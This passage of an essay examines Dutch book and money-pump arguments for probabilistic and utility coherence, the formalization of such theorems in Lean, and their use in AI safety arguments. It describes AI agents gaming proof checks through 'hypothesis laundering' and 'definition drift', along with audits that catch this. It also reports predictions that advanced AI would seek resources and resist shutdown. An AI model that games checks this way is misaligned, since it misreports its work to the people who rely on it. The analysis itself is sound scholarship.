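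This proof requires that each stake sᵢ depend only on the evidence. Suppose the bookmaker secretly knows whether H is true, and the agent's quotient is 0.8. The bookmaker sells the agent a bet on H if H is false and buys one from the agent if H is true. The agent loses 0.80 in the first case and 0.20 in the second, so it loses in every state even though its quotients are coherent. The converse therefore holds only for a bookmaker who knows no more than the agent. In *Is There a Dutch Book Argument for Probability Kinematics?*, Armendt includes the same condition when describing Lewis's argument.

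### What the theorem assumes

Besides this limit on the bookmaker's information, the theorem and its converse have three main hypotheses:

- The possible pieces of evidence form a partition, meaning that exactly one of them is true in each state.
- The agent learns which one is true, and nothing more.
- The agent's update rule is fixed before the evidence arrives.

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Dmitri Gallow showed that agents who conditionalize can face a Dutch book if the possible pieces of evidence overlap. For example, suppose states 1, 2 and 3 are equally likely, and the agent will learn either "1 or 2" or "2 or 3". If it conditionalizes on what it learns, its probability for state 2 rises from 1/3 to 1/2 in both cases. Today the agent sells the bookmaker a bet that pays 1 in state 2 for 1/3, and tomorrow it buys the bet back for 1/2, so it loses 1/6 for certain.

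The agent wrongly ignores how it got the evidence. In state 2, it could have learned either "1 or 2" or "2 or 3". If both were equally likely, the probability of state 2 given that the agent *learned* "1 or 2" is still 1/3. The events "the agent learned 1 or 2" and "the agent learned 2 or 3" do form a partition, and an agent that conditionalizes on them is safe from a Dutch book.

The second hypothesis fails when the evidence is vague. A glimpse of a cloth by candlelight may raise an agent's probability that it is green from 0.3 to 0.7 without making the agent certain of anything. Richard Jeffrey proposed a rule for such cases, in which the agent keeps its probabilities conditional on each colour and averages them, weighted by the new probabilities of the colours. Armendt constructs a Dutch book against agents whose update rules conflict with Jeffrey's. The basic theorem also assumes finitely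 many possible observations, each with positive prior probability, because P(H and E)/P(E) is undefined when P(E) = 0.

The third hypothesis matters because a bookmaker who doesn't know how the agent will react to E can't tell which way to trade. The bookmaker should sell the agent the conditional bet today if the agent will move to 0.6, but buy it if the agent will move to 0.9. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes an exception when the agent already gives a definite probability to moving to 0.6, since a further side bet can then cover the case in which it doesn't. The argument therefore counts against *planning* to depart from conditionalization, but, as Skyrms says, it doesn't show that an agent must have an update rule at all.

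### Forgetting and the reflection principle

Bas van Fraassen used the same bets to argue for a much more controversial principle, called Reflection. It requires an agent's current probability for H, conditional on its probability for H at some later time being r, to equal r. The bookmaker constructs a Dutch book against an agent that violates Reflection by replacing E in the Lewis–Teller bets with "the agent's later probability for H will be r".

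An agent that is certain it will conditionalize on a partition satisfies reflection. Its later probability for H will be r exactly when it learns some Eᵢ with P(H given Eᵢ) = r, and averaging P(H given Eᵢ) over those cases gives r.

Reflection fails when someone expects to forget what they now know. In an example by William Talbott, someone had spaghetti last night and is 99% sure of it. They eat spaghetti about one night in ten, so they expect that in a year they will have forgotten this dinner and will give a probability of 0.1 to having eaten spaghetti that night. Reflection would require them to adopt that probability now. That would be absurd, because the forecast is about their memory and provides no evidence about what they ate.

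The bookmaker can still profit. If the diner is certain of the forecast, they buy a bet on spaghetti today for 0.99 and sell it in a year for 0.10, losing 0.89 whatever they ate. This works only if they also forget the price of the first bet, since they could use it to work out what they had for dinner. The loss comes from forgetting, and giving up a well-founded belief today would be a poor way to prevent it.

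Philosophers have tried to explain why this book should count for less than Lewis's. Christopher Hitchcock suggested looking at what the bookmaker knows, since in the spaghetti case the bookmaker may have to remember something the diner has forgotten. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy replies with David Christensen's example of a drug that will make someone believe in an hour that they can fly, while leaving their memory intact. The bookmaker knows nothing about the world that this person doesn't, but violating reflection is still sensible.

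Rescorla, in *Reflecting on Diachronic Dutch Books*, makes a stronger objection. Van Fraassen's bookmaker has to trade at the right moment, which requires never being wrong about the agent's later probabilities. Suppose the bookmaker wrongly thinks that the diner still remembers, and so never offers to buy the bet back. The diner, who did eat spaghetti, then wins 1 on a bet that cost 0.99. The loss is therefore not certain if the possible outcomes include such mistakes. Rescorla argues that the Dutch book against agents who update by a rule other than conditionalization doesn't depend on such access to their minds.

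A formal statement has to specify whether a state of the world includes the agent's own future beliefs. If it does, the bookmaker misreads those beliefs in some states, and the definition of a sure loss must specify whether the agent has to lose in those states too.

### Refusing the first bet

Patrick Maher objected to Lewis's argument on the grounds that an agent who foresaw the loss would refuse to bet today. Skyrms replied that refusing doesn't help, because the bookmaker can still make the later offer. If E turns out to be true, the bookmaker will offer 0.60 for a bet on H, and the agent will sell. By the agent's present probabilities, that bet will be worth 0.80 if E is true, so the agent will sell it for 0.20 too little. E has a probability of 0.5, so the agent has an expected loss of 0.10 even after refusing to bet today.

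Accepting today's trades also costs 0.10. If the bookmaker pays the agent a small premium on every trade, accepting is slightly better, because it earns three or four premiums and refusing earns at most one. A sophisticated chooser therefore knowingly accepts a sure loss. The bookmaker's plan to return tomorrow is also credible, because a bookmaker who shares the agent's initial probabilities and conditionalizes will value the bet at 0.80 and be glad to buy it for 0.60.

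This reply changes what the argument proves. An agent that refuses today and sells later isn't certain to lose, since it makes 0.60 if E is true and H is false, and breaks even if E is false. It prefers the sure loss only because it compares the two options by expected value. A resolute chooser could also escape by planning to refuse both today's bets and tomorrow's offer of 0.60. But it would then act tomorrow on a probability of 0.8 while believing 0.6, so its bets would look like those of an agent that had conditionalized.

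### Infinitely many bets

Every Dutch book so far has used finitely many bets, but the next one uses infinitely many. A lottery has one ticket for each positive integer, and an agent regards all the tickets as equally likely to win. The agent must give each ticket a quotient of 0, because any positive quotient would add up to more than 1 over enough tickets. It will then sell a bet on any ticket for nothing. If it does this for every ticket, it must pay 1 when one of them wins.

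This is an argument for countable additivity, the axiom that the probabilities of an infinite sequence of mutually exclusive events add up to the probability that one of them happens. The lottery violates it because the tickets' probabilities are all 0 and so add up to 0, although some ticket is certain to win. But the argument works only if the agent's willingness to make each bet commits it to making all of them. If the agent makes only finitely many of these bets, some other ticket may win, and then the agent loses nothing.

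According to Howson's *Beyond finite additivity* (2024), de Finetti rejected countable additivity because it rules out this lottery. He counted a set of quotients as coherent if no *finite* set of bets at those quotients loses for certain. Mathlib's probability measures are countably additive by definition, so a theorem that any quotients safe from finite Dutch books come from such a measure would be false, with the lottery as a counterexample. The conclusion would have to use finitely additive probabilities instead.

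The argument can also prove too much. Easwaran notes in *Why Countable Additivity?* that if agents accept every bet at exactly its fair price, the argument extends to uncountable sets of events. It would then rule out ordinary continuous distributions, such as the one for a dart that is equally likely to land anywhere on a line segment, because each point has probability 0 but the dart must land on one of them.

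Following a suggestion by Skyrms, Easwaran assumes instead that agents accept bets only at strictly favourable prices. In the lottery, the bookmaker can pay 1/3 for the bet on ticket 1, 1/9 for the bet on ticket 2, and so on. The agent collects 1/2 in total and must pay 1, so it still loses. With a bet on each of the uncountably many points on a line, however, any positive payments would add up to an infinite amount, which the bookmaker could not afford. This gives a reason to stop at countable additivity.

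Easwaran also requires that only a finite amount of money change hands when the agent makes the bets. Without a limit like this, even agents that satisfy countable additivity are exploitable. *Bayesianism, Infinite Decisions, and Binding* (Arntzenius, Elga and Hawthorne, 2003) presents an example by Vann McGee in which someone tosses a fair coin until it lands tails.

| Bet | Loses | Gains |
|---|---|---|
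| 1 | $1 if the coin never lands tails | $3 if tails first comes on toss 1 |
| 2 | $4 if tails first comes on toss 1 | $9 if tails first comes on toss 2 |
| 3 | $10 if tails first comes on toss 2 | $21 if tails first comes on toss 3 |

The second bet has an expected value of 9/4 − 4/2, or $0.25, and all the others are favourable too. But an agent that accepts all of them loses exactly $1 in every case. If tails first comes on toss 2, for instance, the agent gains $9 on the second bet and loses $10 on the third.

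Arntzenius and colleagues also give an example without probabilities. Satan has cut an apple into infinitely many pieces and lets Eve take as many as she likes, but if she takes infinitely many, she must leave the Garden of Eden. Eve cares most about staying, and after that about eating as much apple as possible. Whatever she does about the other pieces, she is better off taking piece 1, because one piece can't turn a finite number into an infinite one. The same is true of every other piece, so she takes them all and has to leave.

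If the problem were finite, Eve would have a best selection, and it would include every piece worth taking whatever else she took. Here, adding another piece improves any finite selection, so there is no best selection. Arntzenius and colleagues conclude that an agent choosing everything at once need not choose the option that is better in each part, and that Dutch book arguments have no force when they need infinitely many bets.

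Arntzenius and colleagues think that Eve should take every piece if she decides about one piece at a time and knows that her choice now won't influence her later ones. They blame the result on her inability to bind herself to a plan, not on irrationality. Meacham (2010) argues in *Binding and Its Consequences* that this defence has surprising implications for other debates in decision theory and that we should reject it.

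The case for countable additivity is therefore weaker than the case for finite additivity, because it also needs an infinite version of the package assumption, which the apple example makes doubtful. Easwaran also argues without bets, by comparing the equal lottery with one in which ticket n wins with probability 1/2ⁿ. Every ticket is more likely to win in the second lottery, even though both lotteries have the same tickets and exactly one winner. If that is impossible, the equal lottery does not have a genuine probability distribution. De Finetti's followers could reply that this is possible in infinite lotteries, however strange it seems.

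### Logical induction

*Logical Induction* (Garrabrant et al., 2016) replaces the sure loss with a standard for a betting market that runs forever. Each day, the market prices mathematical sentences, including ones that nobody has yet proved or refuted. A separate process publishes more and more theorems. A trader is a polynomial-time program that decides what to buy and sell each day, and whose trades depend continuously on the prices.

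On each day, the trader's holdings have a value in every world that the theorems published so far do not rule out. The trader exploits the market if these values, taken over all days, have a lower bound but no upper bound, so that it risks only a limited amount but can gain without limit. A market satisfies the logical induction criterion if no such trader exploits it.

This criterion allows many Dutch books, because it counts an agent as exploited only if a bookmaker can gain without limit. A bookmaker who wins 0.20 once from an agent with betting quotients of 0.6 for rain and 0.6 for no rain hasn't exploited the agent. If the agent makes the same mistake every day about a new pair of sentences, the bookmaker's gains grow without limit, and the agent is exploited. An agent that meets the criterion may have incoherent prices on any given day, but Garrabrant and colleagues prove that its prices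 converge to coherent probabilities. They also construct an algorithm that meets the criterion. An agent that cannot tell whether a complicated sentence is a logical truth can therefore meet it, whereas the static Dutch book theorem requires the agent to give all logical truths probability 1 immediately.

Requiring bounded risk also rules out the infinite examples as cases of exploitation. In the coin game, a bookmaker who makes the bets one at a time owes $45 after the fourth bet if tails first comes on toss 4, and the possible debt keeps roughly doubling, so the bookmaker's risk is unbounded. In the lottery, the bookmaker risks nothing by accepting free bets but can never win more than 1, so this is not exploitation either.

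The criterion has a consequence similar to that of an update rule, although it doesn't impose one. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that, for suitable sequences of sentences, the market's price today comes arbitrarily close to its expectation of its own price on a specified later day. This is an approximate, long-run version of a condition that a conditionalizing agent satisfies exactly.

### A formal model of sequential betting

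The two-stage theorem can be stated without much machinery. In Lean, the agent's gain from the later trade on one event could look like this:

```
noncomputable def laterGain {Ω I : Type} (cell : Ω → I)
    (H : Ω → ℝ) (q stake : I → ℝ) (ω : Ω) : ℝ :=
  stake (cell ω) * (H ω - q (cell ω))
```

Here `cell` gives the evidence in each state, `H` is 1 where the event happens and 0 elsewhere, `q` is the agent's quotient after each piece of evidence, and `stake` is the number of bets the agent buys. The types enforce most of the hypotheses. Because `cell` is a function, each state yields exactly one piece of evidence, so the evidence forms a partition. The function `q` fixes the update rule in advance. The type `I → ℝ` lets the stake depend only on the evidence, whereas `Ω → ℝ` would let the bookmaker set it knowing whether the event happened.

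For finitely many states, the theorem then follows from the same convex geometry as the static one. Each later bet on an event A has a gain of 1[Eᵢ](1[A] − qᵢ(A)), where qᵢ(A) is the agent's quotient for A after learning Eᵢ. One can treat this as a bet placed today that the bookmaker calls off unless Eᵢ is true. If no combination of today's bets and these conditional bets loses for certain, separation gives a single probability distribution P under which every one of them has an expected gain of zero. For the later bets, this means that

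P(A and Eᵢ) = qᵢ(A)P(Eᵢ),

which is conditionalization whenever P(Eᵢ) is positive. If P(Eᵢ) is 0, the equation puts no limit on qᵢ(A), which is why Skyrms assumes positive prior probabilities. Coelho's one-period asset-pricing theorem in Lean already covers finitely many gains of this form under the stricter standard, which gives every state a positive probability. Somebody could therefore derive the dynamic theorem from it without formalizing any theory of time.

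Filtrations and adapted processes, from probability theory, are the right objects for modelling longer series of bets. A filtration specifies the events whose truth the agent can determine by each time, a family that grows over time. An adapted process is a quantity whose value at each time depends only on the information available then, as the agent's quotients should. The stakes must depend only on what the bookmaker knows when placing the bet. Information in a filtration never disappears, so filtrations cannot represent Talbott's diner, and a formal version of the reflection argument needs a different model.

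| Part of the model | Formal object | What the libraries supply |
|---|---|---|
| Information over time | Filtration | Definitions in Mathlib and in Isabelle |
| The agent's quotients | Adapted process for each event | Definitions in both |
| Stakes | Process fixed before each result arrives | A hypothesis in Mathlib's lemmas; part of the definition of a trading strategy in Isabelle |
| Sure loss by a fixed date | Total gain below zero in every state | Isabelle has arbitrage, but relative to a given probability measure |
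| Exploitation in the long run | Bookmaker's gain bounded below and unbounded above | Mathlib has the convergence theorem needed for the converse |

The Isabelle definitions come from Mnacho Echenim's *Pricing in Discrete Financial Models* (2018), an entry in the Archive of Formal Proofs. It computes fair prices for financial contracts in markets where trading occurs at discrete times. Its main application is the Cox–Ross–Rubinstein model, in which an asset's price moves up or down by a fixed factor at each step. The entry assumes a probability space, so it cannot by itself derive an agent's probabilities from the absence of Dutch books.

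Mathlib's martingale theory has the same limitation, but it is well suited to the converse. A martingale is a process whose expected next value, given the information so far, equals its current value. If an agent conditionalizes, its successive probabilities for H form a martingale. A bookmaker who buys sₖ bets on H at time k and sells them at time k + 1 gains sₖ(qₖ₊₁ − qₖ), where qₖ is the agent's quotient at time k. If the stakes are bounded, the sum of these gains is also a martingale. Mathlib's `Submartingale.sum_mul_sub` proves the corresponding result, for bounded, nonnegative stakes, about submartingales, whose expected next value is at least their current one. A formalizer would split the stakes into purchases and sales and apply the lemma to each.

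If the number of bets is unlimited, a coherent agent who conditionalizes can still lose with probability 1. Suppose the agent will bet at even odds on each toss of a fair coin, and the bookmaker starts with a stake of 1, doubles it after every loss and stops after the first win. The bookmaker then ends up 1 ahead with probability 1. Restricting the bookmaker's information doesn't rule this out, because the stakes depend only on past tosses, but bounding the bookmaker's losses does. By Doob's convergence theorem, which Mathlib contains, a martingale with a lower bound converges to a finite limit with probability 1. So, by the agent's own probabilities, a bookmaker with bounded losses and bounded stakes has no chance of gaining without limit from an agent who conditionalizes.

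## What recent formalization projects show about cost and error

Formalizing the finite versions of the coherence arguments would now take fairly little human effort, because AI systems can write most of the code. Projects from 2026 suggest that the serious mistakes would be in the definitions and hypotheses, where the kernel cannot detect them.

### The cost of formalizing a paper

Garg built his library, originally called EconCSLib, by formalizing one research paper at a time. By 11 June 2026 it held 11 fully formalized papers, seven of them his own, and three partly formalized ones. An AI agent, OpenAI's Codex running GPT-5.5, wrote all the Lean code while he watched and stepped in when it got stuck. The work took more than 2,000 prompts over about six weeks.

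Formalizing each paper used roughly a week's quota on a $200-a-month subscription. At OpenAI's per-token prices, all the work up to early June would have cost about $16,400. That covers 13 papers in the public library and about five unfinished ones, or around $900 per paper, not counting Garg's own time.

The amount of code needed to formalize a paper varies enormously. Gale and Shapley's 1962 paper on stable matching takes 388 lines, because the shared library already had most of what it needed. A paper on surge pricing for drivers takes 142,131 lines, many of them about strategies that are optimal except on a set of measure zero. The Dutch book theorem, the money pumps and the finite complete-class theorem need only finite sums, trees and linear inequalities, so they should be near the low end of this range. The general complete-class theorem needs measure theory and would probably take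 far more code.

### Matching the statements to the papers

Garg sees the main bottleneck as checking that the Lean statements match those in the paper. Each paper therefore has a short file with only its definitions and theorem statements, which a person can compare with the original without reading any proofs.

The library also uses two language models to check the translations. The first, without access to the paper, translates each Lean statement back into ordinary mathematics. The second checks whether the result is equivalent to the paper's wording. Across all 14 papers, the second model rated 290 of 293 statements as matching, two as mismatched and one as uncertain.

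These figures measure agreement between AI systems, not accuracy. Codex agents wrote the Lean, translated it back and judged the result, and Garg warns that they may make the same mistakes. Humans had reviewed only 10 of the 293 statements, and all 10 came from one paper. They confirmed eight and were uncertain about two, because those depended on the library's own definitions of "convex" and "global minimum". Measuring accuracy would require people who know both Lean and the subject to check a random sample.

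Back-translation can also miss a bad definition. A model may well translate `JensenConvex` as "convex" without checking its definition. It could likewise translate `IsPreference` as "preference" and omit the built-in completeness requirement. Back-translation should work better on the Isabelle theorem `is_linear`, because the misplaced "there exists" is in the statement itself.

The process did reveal an unstated assumption in one of Garg's papers, which is about platforms that combine a product's ratings with a prior estimate of its quality. According to one of its theorems, giving the prior more weight strictly reduces the variance of the product's score. But if every rating is certain to be positive, or every rating negative, the variance is already zero and cannot fall, so the Lean version assumes that the probability of a positive rating is strictly between 0 and 1. The agent also found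 that a bound in another paper appeared to be missing a factor of 2.

Garg reasonably regards the assumption about ratings as trivial, but an assumption that looks equally minor may matter in a money pump. For example, the hypothesis that every strict preference survives some small fee excludes agents that have cyclic preferences but would never pay to trade.

### What an archive can check

Lean Pool is much larger, with 211 projects and about 3.2 million lines of Lean in September 2026. AI systems wrote the proofs in 102 projects, people wrote them in 70, and the other 39 are mixed. Ilin states that only one page of the paper about the archive is human-written and AI produced almost all the rest. The paper's figures come from the archive's own records, but its judgments about how well the archive works need independent confirmation.

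A completed project must contain no `sorry`, use no axioms beyond Lean's three standard ones, and have a licence that permits reuse. Its authors must also describe each main result in ordinary language. A program can check most of this, but not whether the description matches the Lean statement, so Lean Pool used an AI reviewer for that. Ilin lists statement mismatches, incomplete results and missing attributions among the problems the reviewer raised, but doesn't say how many there were of each.

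Nobody independently assessed the accuracy of these reviews, so it is unclear how far to trust them. Repeated reviews of the same submission agreed in only 37 of 69 comparisons. Some of the disagreement may be legitimate, because the code or the reviewing model could have changed between reviews. The maintainers had switched the service off by the September count.

A statement can also change after the archive has accepted it. When Lean Pool upgraded to Lean 4.34.0, 97 of the 191 projects it tested no longer compiled. AI agents repaired them, strengthening some auxiliary hypotheses, such as those about measurability, in the process. As Ilin notes, a successful build does not show that every declaration still means what it did. Anyone who relies on an archived Dutch book theorem should therefore compare its statement and definitions before and after each upgrade.

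### A theorem that assumes its hardest step

*A Kernel-Clean Lean Mechanization of Classical Lottery in Action* (Li, Tsetlin and Wang, 2026) formalizes part of the theory of utility for options with several attributes, such as a car's price and comfort. An additive representation gives each value of each attribute a number, and the agent prefers the option with the higher total. Peter Wakker proved that certain conditions on the agent's preferences guarantee such a representation. Gérard Debreu and Tjalling Koopmans studied when the resulting utilities are concave.

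The Lean theorem `wakker_IV_2_7` contains no `sorry` and uses only the standard axioms, but one of its hypotheses supplies the construction of the additive representation, which is the hard part of Wakker's proof. A companion theorem is meant to show that seven axioms and a condition ruling out trivial cases are enough for a "smooth" representation, but it also takes that implication as a hypothesis.

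Li and colleagues name each such hypothesis and explain that a theorem with a clean axiom report can still have assumptions. But someone who saw only the theorem's name and the axiom report would think that Lean had checked Wakker's whole proof. A Dutch book theorem could mislead in the same way if it assumed that quotients with no sure loss match some probability distribution, and then presented this as its conclusion.

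Writing out these hypotheses exposed a false one. An early version required the utility difference between two fixed options to equal every possible number. A simple additive example refuted it, and Li and colleagues corrected the definition by letting the two options vary.

Their account of what they proved has a more serious problem, which concerns a condition called double cancellation. They say this condition does not follow from the basic axioms. Here (x, b) means an option with value x on the first attribute and b on the second. For indifference, the condition is that if (x, b) is exactly as good as (y, a), and (y, c) is exactly as good as (z, b), then (x, c) is exactly as good as (z, a).

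Their abstract presents a preference with an additive representation as a counterexample. But every such preference satisfies the condition. If f and g are the utilities of the two attributes, the two assumptions are

f(x) + g(b) = f(y) + g(a) and f(y) + g(c) = f(z) + g(b).

Adding them and cancelling gives the conclusion, f(x) + g(c) = f(z) + g(a). Li and colleagues themselves list a Lean lemma to this effect. The theorem they cite for their main claim is about whether a certain grid of values is dense. They also describe a different preference that violates double cancellation, but it shows only that the condition doesn't follow from one independence axiom. All these theorems can be valid in Lean while the abstract misdescribes what they prove.

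### Premises in functions and types

Statisticians have argued about Allan Birnbaum's theorem since 1962. It states that two principles about evidence, taken together, are equivalent to a third, more controversial one:

- **Sufficiency.** If a summary of the data keeps all the information about the unknown quantity, two results with the same summary provide the same evidence.
- **Conditionality.** If a coin toss decides which of two experiments to perform, only the experiment actually performed matters.
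- **Likelihood.** Two results provide the same evidence if their probabilities are proportional across all values of the unknown quantity.

The likelihood principle conflicts with common statistical practice. *Birnbaum's principles in Venn diagrams* (Lincovil Curivil and Patriota, 2026) gives an example in which one result has probability 0.1 under the first hypothesis and 0.2 under the second, while a result of another experiment has probabilities 0.2 and 0.4. The principle treats the two results as the same evidence, but their p-values against the first hypothesis are 0.1 and 0.2.

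Formalizing the theorem in Lean required making explicit a correspondence between outcomes that an earlier treatment on paper had left implicit. Suppose a coin toss comes up tails, and someone then rolls a die and gets 1. The outcome of the die experiment is 1, but the outcome of the whole procedure is the pair (tails, 1). These belong to different sets, so the formal definition of conditionality has to specify which outcomes correspond.

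The larger premise is that a single procedure, Ev, assigns evidence to every result of every experiment. The principles then become equations between values of Ev. Lincovil Curivil and Patriota show that a chain of four conditionality steps connects any two results with proportional likelihoods, so Ev must have the same value for both because equality is transitive. They stress that this last step is automatic once there is a single Ev, and that the theorem does not settle whether evidence should be represented this way. A statistician who thinks an experiment's design matters can accept the proof and still object to that representation.

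Separability enters the `solve` function for money pumps in the same way, without ever appearing as a hypothesis.

Types can also hide premises, as Robert Aumann's agreement theorem shows. Lean Pool includes a formalization of the theorem, and Ilin cites an accompanying paper by Ruize Chen and colleagues, subtitled "Aumann's Theorem and Assumption Accounting in Lean". The theorem is about two people who start with the same probabilities and then receive different information. If their new probabilities for an event H are common knowledge, the two must be equal. Common knowledge means that both people know the probabilities, both know that both know them, and so on.

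The proof starts with the smallest event M that is common knowledge. The first person's possible pieces of information divide M into separate parts, and that person assigns H the same probability, q₁, in each part. Averaging over the parts gives P(H given M) = q₁. The same argument for the second person gives P(H given M) = q₂, so q₁ = q₂.

A list of the theorem's assumptions should include the shared starting probabilities and that the parts do not overlap. The second assumption is easy to overlook in Lean, because a function like `cell` in the betting model builds it into a type, without a separate hypothesis.

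The theorem fails without that condition. In the earlier example of three equally likely states, the person who conditionalizes on "1 or 2" or on "2 or 3" always ends with a probability of 1/2 for state 2. A second person learns nothing and stays at 1/3. Neither probability varies from state to state, so both are common knowledge, yet the two people disagree. An account of assumptions that covered only axioms and named hypotheses would omit the condition.

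### Checking for strengthened hypotheses

*Hypothesis-Disciplined Multi-Agent Automated Formalization of Asymptotic Statistical Theory* describes two ways in which an AI agent can appear to finish a proof when it has not. In "hypothesis laundering", the agent takes the step it cannot prove and adds it to the theorem as a hypothesis. In "definition drift", it hides the step in a definition. Either way, the code can compile without a `sorry`.

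To prevent this, a separate AI agent compares each hypothesis of a main theorem, and each part of the project's own definitions, with a textbook. It sorts them into four classes:

| Class | Basis | Treatment |
|---|---|---|
| High-confidence | The textbook contains it word for word | Accept, with the quotation and page |
| Lean artifact | Lean or Mathlib needs it to express the idea | Accept, with a specific technical reason |
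| Implied | A sentence in the textbook implies it | Accept, with the sentence |
| Potential drift | None in the textbook | Remove, unless there is evidence that it is needed and the user approves |

The agent may not defend a hypothesis merely by calling it "implicit in book". A program also compares each main theorem and the definitions behind it with a saved copy and reports any change. Lean Pool could use a similar program to detect statements that change during upgrades.

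Some formal definitions need extra conditions. One of the project's definitions requires an integral to shrink quickly. Mathlib gives an integral the value 0 when the function is not integrable, so a badly behaved statistical model could meet that requirement just because its function is not integrable. The definition therefore also requires the function inside the square to be square-integrable. `IsBayesEstimator` needs a similar safeguard because it accepts a "prior" that assigns 0 to everything.

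This audit would probably have caught the faulty continuity axiom in the Lean proof of the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem, because the axiom differs from the textbook version. The audit also checks that a theorem's assumptions can all be true together, but that check alone would have missed the fault, because an agent that is indifferent between all lotteries satisfies the faulty axioms. A better test would require an example with at least one strict preference.

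The audit only checks a formalization against its source, so it also cannot resolve disputes about the source itself. If a book on money pumps assumes separability, a formalization that copies the assumption passes the audit.

### A money pump that passes every check

Suppose a formalizer models an agent that receives a list of offers and accepts each one it prefers to what it holds:

```
def finalHolding {O : Type} (better : O → O → Bool)
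    (start : O) (offers : List O) : O :=
  offers.foldl
    (fun held x => if better x held then x else held) start

theorem pump {O : Type} (better : O → O → Bool)
    (A C₁ B₂ A₃ : O) (h₁ : better C₁ A)
    (h₂ : better B₂ C₁) (h₃ : better A₃ B₂) :
    finalHolding better A [C₁, B₂, A₃] = A₃ := by
  simp [finalHolding, h₁, h₂, h₃]
```

Each subscript is the number of fees paid. The theorem is that an agent who has these three preferences and starts with A makes all three trades and ends with A minus three fees.

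This would pass all the mechanical checks. The proof has no `sorry` and uses no unusual axioms, and the theorem's hypotheses are consistent. A language model could translate it back into English as "an agent with these cyclic preferences accepts every offer and loses three fees", and a second model could match that to many textbook accounts of the money pump.

But the theorem assumes a myopic agent. This assumption is in `foldl`, which processes each offer without using the rest of the list, so it doesn't appear among the hypotheses. If the same offers form a tree in which a refusal ends the trading, and the agent also prefers C₁ to A₃, `solve` returns C₁, which the agent prefers to A. The theorem therefore doesn't support the usual claim that agents with cyclic preferences lose money.

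A formalizer can make the assumption explicit by letting the choice rule vary and adding a hypothesis such as `IsMyopic`. Anyone applying the theorem to a particular agent would then have to prove that the agent is myopic. The library should also include the result for `solve`, so that anyone searching for the money pump also finds the agent that escapes it.

Even a perfect Lean translation of a result about incomplete preferences can be misread. A theorem that loss is possible would fairly translate "an agent with preferential gaps can end up with a dominated outcome", but readers could still cite it as proof that loss is unavoidable. A library can reduce this risk by making clear in the theorem's name that the loss is only possible.

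## From the theorems to claims about AI systems

AI safety writers usually use these theorems in an argument with two premises. The first is that an agent whose preferences don't fit expected-utility maximization is liable to choose something worse, by its own standards, than another available option. The second is that sufficiently advanced AI systems will not make such choices. They conclude that these systems will maximize expected utility, and many go on to predict that the systems will seek resources and resist shutdown. Mathematics could establish the first premise, but no proof assistant can check the second, because it is a prediction about AI systems.

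### Three versions of the claim

The computer scientist Steve Omohundro seems to have made the argument first. In a 2007 paper on self-improving AI, he presented the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem as "derived from a lack of vulnerabilities rather than from given axioms". In *The Basic AI Drives* (2008), he argued that self-improving systems would tend to become rational in this sense. His claim requires a theorem that derives all four axioms from the sole assumption that nobody can exploit the agent. The 2007 derivation of completeness fails because it assumes that any relation without cycles is transitive and that any transitive relation ranks every pair. The holiday traveller's preferences are transitive but don't rank scuba against safari.

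Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the founders of AI alignment as a field, stated his version of the claim in the title of an essay, *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities*. This claim needs a theorem about decisions, showing that an agent that never makes a dominated choice must choose as if it were maximizing some utility function.

Abram Demski, another alignment researcher, preferred to start from the complete-class theorem because it evaluates decision rules by their consequences. The theorem provides a prior, but not a utility function, for an agent that avoids dominated rules.

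### Thornley's objection

Elliott Thornley, who proposed the choice rule that protects agents with preferential gaps, reviewed the theorems that writers had cited and concluded that none of them states the first premise. Savage's theorem and the Bolker–Jeffrey theorem resemble the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem but also derive the agent's probabilities from its preferences. Cox's theorem starts from conditions on degrees of belief.

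| Theorem | What it derives | Does it mention a loss? | What it assumes about preferences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Von Neumann–Morgenstern | A utility function | No | All four axioms |
| Savage; Bolker–Jeffrey | A utility function and probabilities | No | Completeness, transitivity and further axioms |
| Cox | Degrees of belief that behave like probabilities | No | Nothing |
| Dutch book | Betting quotients that match a probability distribution | Yes | One price for buying and selling each bet |
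| Complete-class | A prior | Yes | Real-valued losses, which are always comparable |

The theorems that derive a utility function contain no losses, and the theorems about losses do not derive a utility function.

Gustafsson's money pumps come closer, but Thornley objects that they depend on how the agent chooses. An agent that remembers what it has turned down escapes the pump for completeness. Thornley adds that Gustafsson's pumps for the other axioms assume completeness, so they lose their support if the argument for completeness fails. This second objection is too strong for strict cycles. The pump in which the agent pays at the start uses only the preferences A⁻ ≻ B, B ≻ C and C ≻ A, so a sophisticated chooser pays whether or not its other preferences are complete. The objection does hold for an agent that prefers X to Y and Y to Z but has a preferential gap between X and Z, because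 its preferences violate transitivity without forming a cycle that an exploiter could use.

Some readers replied to Thornley that the theorems bear on coherence whatever they are called, since the Dutch book theorem is about sure losses. This part of the dispute is mostly about words. Thornley contrasts theorems with money-pump arguments, which need substantive assumptions. But a money-pump argument becomes a theorem once its assumptions are stated as hypotheses, and the result about `solve` and cyclic preferences is an example. The main disagreement is over whether advanced AI systems would satisfy the hypotheses.

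Other readers defended completeness as reasonable. A common argument is that an agent facing two options has to choose something. Thornley answers that an agent can choose arbitrarily between options separated by a preferential gap, as the holiday traveller does, without being indifferent between them.

The definition of a loss also matters. One reader described an agent with intransitive preferences that would pay to avoid getting more options, and thought this was close enough to a dominated choice to justify keeping transitivity. Thornley agreed that the behaviour looked irrational, but pointed out that the agent never settled for something it liked less than another available option.

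The same exchange produced a proposal for a weaker theorem, that an agent with transitive but incomplete preferences may behave as though it picked a utility function at random before the game and then maximized it. The proposal holds in finite trees without chance events, because every undominated outcome comes first in some complete ranking that respects the agent's preferences. With chance events, the agent must also be able to randomize, as in the complete-class theorem. Otherwise it may choose an option that is not the best for any of its utility functions or for any weighted average of them.

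### Whether training removes exploitable behaviour

The AI researcher Katja Grace defends a modest form of the second premise. She argues that coherence arguments imply a pressure towards goal-directed behaviour, since an agent that loses by its own standards has a reason to change. The philosopher Adam Bales argues against a stronger inference, that advanced AI will act like an expected-utility maximizer because it will avoid exploitation. Both can be right, because an agent can be under this pressure without ever becoming a perfect maximizer.

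The pressure is also weaker and less specific than the argument requires. Training can only penalize losses that occur during training, and competition can only penalize those that occur in use, so a system could keep a cyclic preference indefinitely if nobody offered it the trades that exploit it. When a loss does occur, a developer can prevent another in more than one way. A developer whose purchasing agent lost $20 on the traveller's two swaps could complete the agent's preferences by giving it a fixed ranking, but could also leave them incomplete and give the agent a record of the options it had turned down or an instruction to refuse second swaps.

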